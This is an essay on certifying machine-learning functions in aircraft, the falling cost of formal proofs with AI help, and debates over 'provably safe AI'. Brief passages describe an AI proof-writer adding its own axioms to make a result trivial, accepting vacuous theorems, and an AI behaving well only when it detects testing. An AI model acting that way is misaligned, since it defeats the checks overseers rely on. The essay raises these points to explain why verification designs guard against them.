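The standards organization ASTM International published F3269, a practice for runtime assurance, in 2017. It first covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. The practice describes how monitors and fallbacks can keep a complex function within safe limits when engineers cannot verify the function itself. It does not list approved functions, and the aircraft's safety assessment still determines the required assurance level. Some engineers hope that if they verify the monitor, fallback and switching logic thoroughly enough, regulators will accept a main controller that could not meet current standards on its own.

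Regulators have not settled whether to allow learned functions to rely on runtime safeguards. In its roadmap, the FAA treats runtime assurance as a research topic and asks what evidence would justify confidence in the fallback. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) is more receptive. It warns that AI can create risks that are hard to quantify, and says it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve them without "architectural mitigation", meaning protection built into the surrounding system.

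For civil aircraft, the required evidence again depends on the assurance level. Below level A, a failure would be hazardous (level B), major (C) or minor (D). The usual evidence under DO-178C does not suit neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can exercise every unit in a network, so the share of units exercised does not show whether the tests were adequate.

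### Europe: guidance first, then rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to write general guidance before approving many applications. It also classifies AI by how it works with people. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it works with a person who oversees it, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human involvement. These numbers are separate from the letters that rate the severity of a failure, so a system can be both Level 1 and level C.

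EASA will initially accept learned components only if they contain no level A or B items, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Developers must train the components on examples with known answers, and the components cannot keep learning in service. EASA does not allow a lower assurance level for a learned component on the grounds that it is part of a larger system. Applicants must document their training data, show that the network tolerates small disturbances, and give a numerical bound on how much worse it could perform on new inputs.

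The agency has begun to turn this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, that covers Levels 1 and 2 and responds to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency had not yet answered them, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released new draft guidance that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. Consultation ended in August.

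EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarizes a joint study with Collins on the role of proof. The study used a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use these estimates, so a wrong one has no immediate effect on a flight. Collins checked the network's monotonicity, its stability under small changes to known inputs, and its robustness, which here means acceptable behaviour near the limits of its intended conditions.

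The study concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of EASA's main objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal methods as one of several kinds of evidence that EASA is exploring, alongside runtime monitors and automatically generated tests.

### The joint standard, ED-324

The European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE International have worked since 2019 on a common standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. It covers airborne equipment and air traffic management, and would do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the first version as limited to functions that the safety assessment assigns to level C or below. As in EASA's initial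 policy, networks must learn from examples with known answers and stay fixed in service. A later version would cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released that month, still listed it as under development. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee had not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

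They also report that the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished network. The FAA wants evidence about properties such as the network's expected error and its sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Network verifiers can already calculate bounds on sensitivity for small networks, so this emphasis could give proof a larger role.

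### The American approach: individual projects first

The FAA uses existing rules where it can and settles new questions project by project. Its first example is a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore. The function uses a small neural network in place of a slower calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA approved a method for showing that the function complies with the rules at level D. The evidence included the network's design, operating limits, training data and test results. The network had to meet all the usual requirements.

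The FAA has not set a permanent upper limit, but wants experience with less critical functions before it considers more critical ones. The same function may get a different level on a different aircraft. Loss of control could kill everyone on board an airliner, but the roadmap suggests that level D may be enough for a system on a small drone, even if its failure could cause loss of control.

| | Highest assurance level | Functions | Role of proof |
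|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's initial policy | C | Assisting people or working under their oversight | Possible evidence for stability, robustness and intended behaviour |
| ED-324, first version in draft | C | Aircraft and air traffic systems, with networks that stay fixed in service | Possible evidence that training introduced no unintended behaviour |
| FAA | No fixed limit; one method approved at D | Case by case, starting with advice to pilots | Research topic |

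### Small networks in critical functions

These limits depend on the consequences of failure, but whether a proof succeeds depends mostly on the network and the available specification. A level C function that interprets camera images may be impossible to verify, but tools have proved many properties of the small ACAS Xu networks, whose function is far more critical.

Cofer therefore proposes two ways to start. For level D functions of any complexity, developers would treat the network as a black box and test whether it meets its requirements. For simple networks, regulators could allow levels up to A. Such a network would take a few inputs with known ranges, such as speed and distance, but no images. Developers would have to rule out unintended behaviour by formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Neither EASA's initial policy nor the draft of ED-324 permits this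 at levels A and B.

The regulators have good reason to be cautious, because a verifier proves only the properties that someone has written down. Cofer's proposal is most convincing when a network replaces an existing calculation to save time or memory, because engineers can compare the network with the original calculation over its whole range of inputs.

Proof tools may become easier to approve. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. An AI system could then write a proof without meeting certification standards itself, if a trustworthy checker confirmed every step.

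The FAA estimated in its 2024 roadmap that regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned functions within three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report published in June 2026, still recommends new AI-specific standards and more research into real-time monitoring.

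## The cost of proof and proposals for provably safe AI, 2009 to 2026

For most software, a proof has cost more than its developers would pay. The usual point of comparison is seL4, an operating-system kernel from the Australian research centre NICTA. A kernel controls which programs can use which memory and devices, so an error in it can undermine every other program. *seL4* (2009) reported a proof that the kernel's C code always behaves as an abstract specification requires. This implies that the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

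The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. It ran to 200,000 lines in the theorem prover Isabelle, about 27 for each line of C it covered. It left out the start-up code and assumed that the compiler, assembly code and hardware worked correctly. Researchers later proved that the compiled kernel matched the C code, so the result no longer depends on the compiler.

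NICTA (2009) broke down the effort, which came to about 25 person-years:

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing the kernel | 2 |
| Writing and testing the C code | About 0.2 |
| Building general tools for the proof | 10 |
| Proving the kernel correct | 12 |

Other accounts give 20 person-years for the verification alone. With the tools in place, NICTA estimated that a second proof of this kind would take 6 person-years, while conventional engineering of such a kernel takes 4 to 6. By one estimate, inspecting Darlington's shutdown software had taken about 35 person-years, so this was progress, but proof still took too much work for ordinary software.

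Testing had found 16 bugs in seL4, and the verification found about 460. Of those, roughly 160 were in the C code, 150 in the design and 150 in the specification.

### An unmanned helicopter under attack

HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tried seL4 on a cyber-physical system. Engineers moved the mission computer of Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter onto seL4, which isolated the computer's programs from one another. During a flight in Arizona in 2017, rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick used in maintenance attacked the computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) reports that the attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

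The kernel confined the camera software, so the engineers did not have to prove that software correct. A proof about fewer than 10,000 lines of code can therefore protect a much larger system. But the kernel's proof covers how programs share a computer, not rotors or wind, so it could not show that the helicopter would fly safely. The flight also tested only attacks that someone had thought of.

### What AI has changed

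In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes.

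Each library in OSS-Fuzz comes with short test programs that pass an input to the library. The researchers automatically turned these tests into specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 of the test programs, that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing could never test them all.

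Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs fill 180 million lines. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Attempting a proof exposes such errors because it is impossible to prove that a program never writes outside its memory if some input makes it do so.

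The guarantee covers single-threaded test programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and running in a mathematical model of that processor and of Linux. It does not cover library functions that the tests never call. A library that decodes a picture wrongly but exits normally still satisfies the guarantee, unless the test contains an assertion about the picture. Claude separately proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, meets the published standard, which is a much stronger claim.

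Other groups have extended such proofs to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes how AI models and human experts together produced a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the architecture of most PCs and servers. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol for ARM processors. Their AI agents proved, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified code and are about 6.5 million lines long.

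All three projects worked on compiled programs, so their proofs depend on a model of what each instruction does rather than on a compiler. The same model works for every program on a given processor.

The fall in human effort is hard to measure, but *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) allows a rough comparison with seL4 because both projects used the same prover. Traytel, who claims no expertise in financial mathematics, asked Claude to prove a recent theorem from that field. With occasional encouragement, Claude wrote more than 100,000 lines in three weeks. At the average rate of the seL4 proofs, one person would have needed about six years to write as much. The theorem is unrelated to software, and AI-written proofs tend to be long-winded, so the true saving may be smaller.

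In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production use. Six months later, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) said that AI had made formal verification mainstream, citing new companies and interest from leading software developers. Interest has probably grown faster than use, but the main economic argument against proving ordinary programs correct has become much weaker.

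### How far this reaches into control systems

The large proofs of 2026 concern programs that read files or encrypt messages, while AI-written proofs about vehicles are much smaller. In the drone study by Vin and colleagues, Claude Code wrote the Lean proofs in minutes. These proofs combined contracts between components, but the evidence about how the drone flies came from simulation.

Astrée's analysis of Airbus programs had shown that the simplest properties of control software could be proved without AI. But Airbus had restricted those programs in ways that made them easier to analyse, whereas the programmers of the 123 libraries had not written them with proof in mind. AI could therefore help most with control programs written without such restrictions, and with proofs that a program computes the right command.

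AI could also help with proofs about motion by proposing invariants. If it suggested one for the braking car, KeYmaera X would accept it only if the rest of the proof went through, so a wrong guess would waste a little computing time. The arithmetic can still be slow to decide, and someone still has to measure how well the brakes work on a wet road.

### Trusting a proof from an untrusted author

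Language models make mistakes, and nobody can read 180 million lines to find them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this does not matter, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine closely or even verify.

Suppose an AI system has to prove that the reactor's rod motor has no power at some moment, and it has already proved that the motor has no power if the latch is set. The checker has a rule that derives B from "A" and "A implies B", so it accepts the conclusion only when the AI also supplies a proof that the latch is set. It does not accept a persuasive explanation in place of that proof. The same holds if the author is malicious, so a reader can rely on the proof without knowing anything about the author, which is unusual among the things an AI can produce.

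This works only if the proof's author cannot change what has to be proved or the assumptions allowed. An AI that could add its own axioms might add "the motor never has power", which would make the result trivial to prove. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore separate specification from proof. People guide one agent in writing the specification and approve it. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and Lean's checker accepts only proofs of the approved statement.

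A proof checker cannot determine whether that statement is the right one. A program that never powers the motor satisfies "the motor has no power while the latch is set", but the reactor could never start. A theorem that begins "if the pressure is above 165 bar and below 160 bar" is true whatever follows, because no pressure meets both conditions. An engineer who wants a working reactor would notice such a result, but an AI system trained to complete proofs may be more likely to accept it.

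A proof may also be about something other than the program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny asked Claude to formalize one of the company's software packages in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but deny that this kind of exercise shows the code is correct, because the proofs are about the AI's own model of the code. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in there being work left for humans, but their argument is sound. Proofs about compiled programs avoid this gap between model and program.

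The part that people must trust can still be large. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, three times the length of seL4's C code. AI can also help write specifications. In an evaluation summarized by ScienceToStartup, Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a collection of small programming problems in Lean. The benchmark's stricter comparison, which covered only the problems that had no errors themselves, accepted 81.3%. These problems come with a clear description of what the program should do, which engineers often lack for a new vehicle.

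### Proposals for provably safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only reliable way to control an AI system more intelligent than people, since no intelligence can do what is provably impossible. They propose running advanced AI only on hardware that will not execute a program without a proof that the program obeys stated safety rules.

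They apply this to a terrorist who uses AI to design and spread a virus. The design software would not produce a dangerous sequence, the DNA synthesis machine would not make any sequence without a safety proof, and drones would not disperse the virus. Each stage would be a separate barrier, so the attack would fail even if one were missing.

Current tools cannot directly prove that a large AI model follows such rules. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a way around this. Researchers trained a network to add numbers, used software to extract the algorithm it had learned as a Python program, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The program would then be deployed in place of the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The method only works if the network has learned something that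 can be written as a short program, which is plausible for addition but much less so for recognizing pedestrians.

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its three parts are shown here for a hypothetical delivery drone and for a DNA synthesis machine, one of the paper's own examples.

| Part | Delivery drone | DNA synthesis machine |
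|---|---|---|
| World model: how the AI's actions affect the world | The drone's motion, its motors and the wind | How a sequence affects cells, bodies and populations |
| Safety specification: which effects are acceptable | The chance of a crash stays below a set limit | The risk of harmful use stays below a set limit |
| Verifier: produces a proof that others can check | Proves that a flight plan meets the limit | Proves that making a given sequence meets the limit |

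The scheme has the same form as Rushby's conditional theorem, with the world model as the assumptions. It also requires the model to represent its uncertainty explicitly, including where the probabilities are unknown. Suppose engineers have measured a one-in-a-million chance per flight that the drone's motor fails, but know only that the chance of a gust too strong for the controller is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The verifier must use the higher figure, so the lowest limit it can prove is 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴, or about 1 crash in 9,900 flights.

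Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests are a poor substitute for proof, because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. An AI system might also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only during tests.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build a system of this kind through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 with £59 million under Dalrymple's direction. One group of researchers was to develop languages for world models and specifications, another was to train AI to write models and proofs, and a third was to test the results in practical areas such as power networks.

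### Can a proof reach the physical world?

Andrew Dickson published a detailed criticism of these proposals in 2024. He starts from the premise, which Fetzer had argued in 1988, that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check the design of its landing-navigation computer, but nobody had proved that the rover would land. About half of missions to Mars have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. Dickson concludes that proofs will at best describe rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods.

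Omohundro replied that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have reliable models built on them. He added that nobody needs to verify arbitrary machines, because engineers can design new ones so that a proof is possible.

Dickson's premise is correct, as the proofs of 2026 show, since even the most thorough of them cover only a model of the processor. The conclusion about short periods is too strong, because the proofs about the braking car and two of Teuber and colleagues' networks have no time limit. Omohundro's argument from design also has good support, with examples ranging from SPARK to the Paris metro. The argument from physics is weaker, because the consequences of known laws can be hard to compute, even for some small nonlinear systems.

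### Biology, persuasion and missing data

Dickson's next premise is that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell with 2 billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. False information is no easier to model, since a true statement or a real photograph can mislead out of context. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same criticism of the DNA proposal and estimates that the proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

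Dalrymple and colleagues would answer that a verifier needs only a cautious upper limit on the risk, not an exact prediction. That helps where a cautious limit still permits useful work. For example, engineers could restrict a synthesis machine to an approved list of sequences and prove that its software obeys the list. But the proof would not show that the listed sequences are safe, and researchers would be unable to make new ones. Assessing any sequence outside the list requires biological knowledge that researchers lack and that faster theorem proving does not provide. The results of 2025 and 2026 have weakened this objection less than any of Dickson's others.

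The third premise concerns measurements, since even a perfect model needs data about its starting conditions. Dickson mentions a 2024 map of one cubic millimetre of human brain that took up 1.4 petabytes. A map of the whole brain at that resolution would need about a million times as much storage. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and suggest inferring the missing facts from observations while allowing for uncertainty.

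Engineers solved much of this problem for machines long ago. A proof about a car can start from a range of speeds and positions, and a monitor can allow for small sensor errors by braking slightly earlier. This works because speed and position are enough to determine whether the car can stop. Nobody knows which few numbers would determine whether a virus is dangerous, so the objection still holds for biology.

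### Will AI help in time?

In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would probably get better at proofs, but did not expect it to help decisively with models and specifications until superintelligence arrived, which would be too late. Omohundro replied that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and that this would make applications in safety possible.

The experts were right about theorem proving. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days, largely without help. The proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A community of mathematicians had been working towards the same goal since 2024. The proofs about libraries and Signal followed within ten weeks, so the expected applications now exist, at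 least for software.

Dickson's distinction between proofs and models has held up better than the prediction about timing. AI that is not superintelligent already drafts useful specifications for programs. Zheng and colleagues think it can also extract requirements from documents and point out missing assumptions in a vehicle's design. They want engineers to check every draft for consistency, trace it to the system's requirements and compare it with observed behaviour. Software can do the consistency check alone, but the comparison with behaviour requires experiments, which can run only as fast as the physical processes they test.

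### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson's last premise is that people could not easily check a guarantee about a physical system. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that rival companies or governments could rely on a shared proof without trusting each other. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a DNA synthesis machine matches the one in the proof and has no hidden parts or manufacturing defects. Someone using a chatbot over the internet could not even inspect the computer. Any guarantee would therefore require continual inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

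The proofs about compiled programs partly address this problem. Such a proof refers to an exact sequence of bytes, so anyone with a copy of the program can compare it with the one in the theorem and rerun the checker. This would let two rivals agree about a program on their own computers. It does not help with a program on someone else's server or show that a chip matches its design. Tegmark and Omohundro's special hardware is meant to solve these two problems, but a buyer would then have to check the hardware. Inspection would still be necessary, as Dickson says, though it could focus on a few standard components.

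*Formal Verification is Overrated* adds an objection that applies whether or not the proofs are possible. It supports verified software tools but argues that they cannot replace work on the safety of general AI, because companies that restricted themselves to verified tools would lose to competitors that did not. Cheaper proofs would not remove this disadvantage, which comes from giving up general AI.

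In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making it illegal to build AI with general human-level abilities without at least a numerical limit on its risks, just as companies may not sell drugs without one. The comparison supports a weaker requirement than proof, because drug companies establish their limits by clinical trials. Trials can show that a drug harms fewer than one patient in a thousand, but not that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. A single failure of the kind Tegmark fears could be irreversible.
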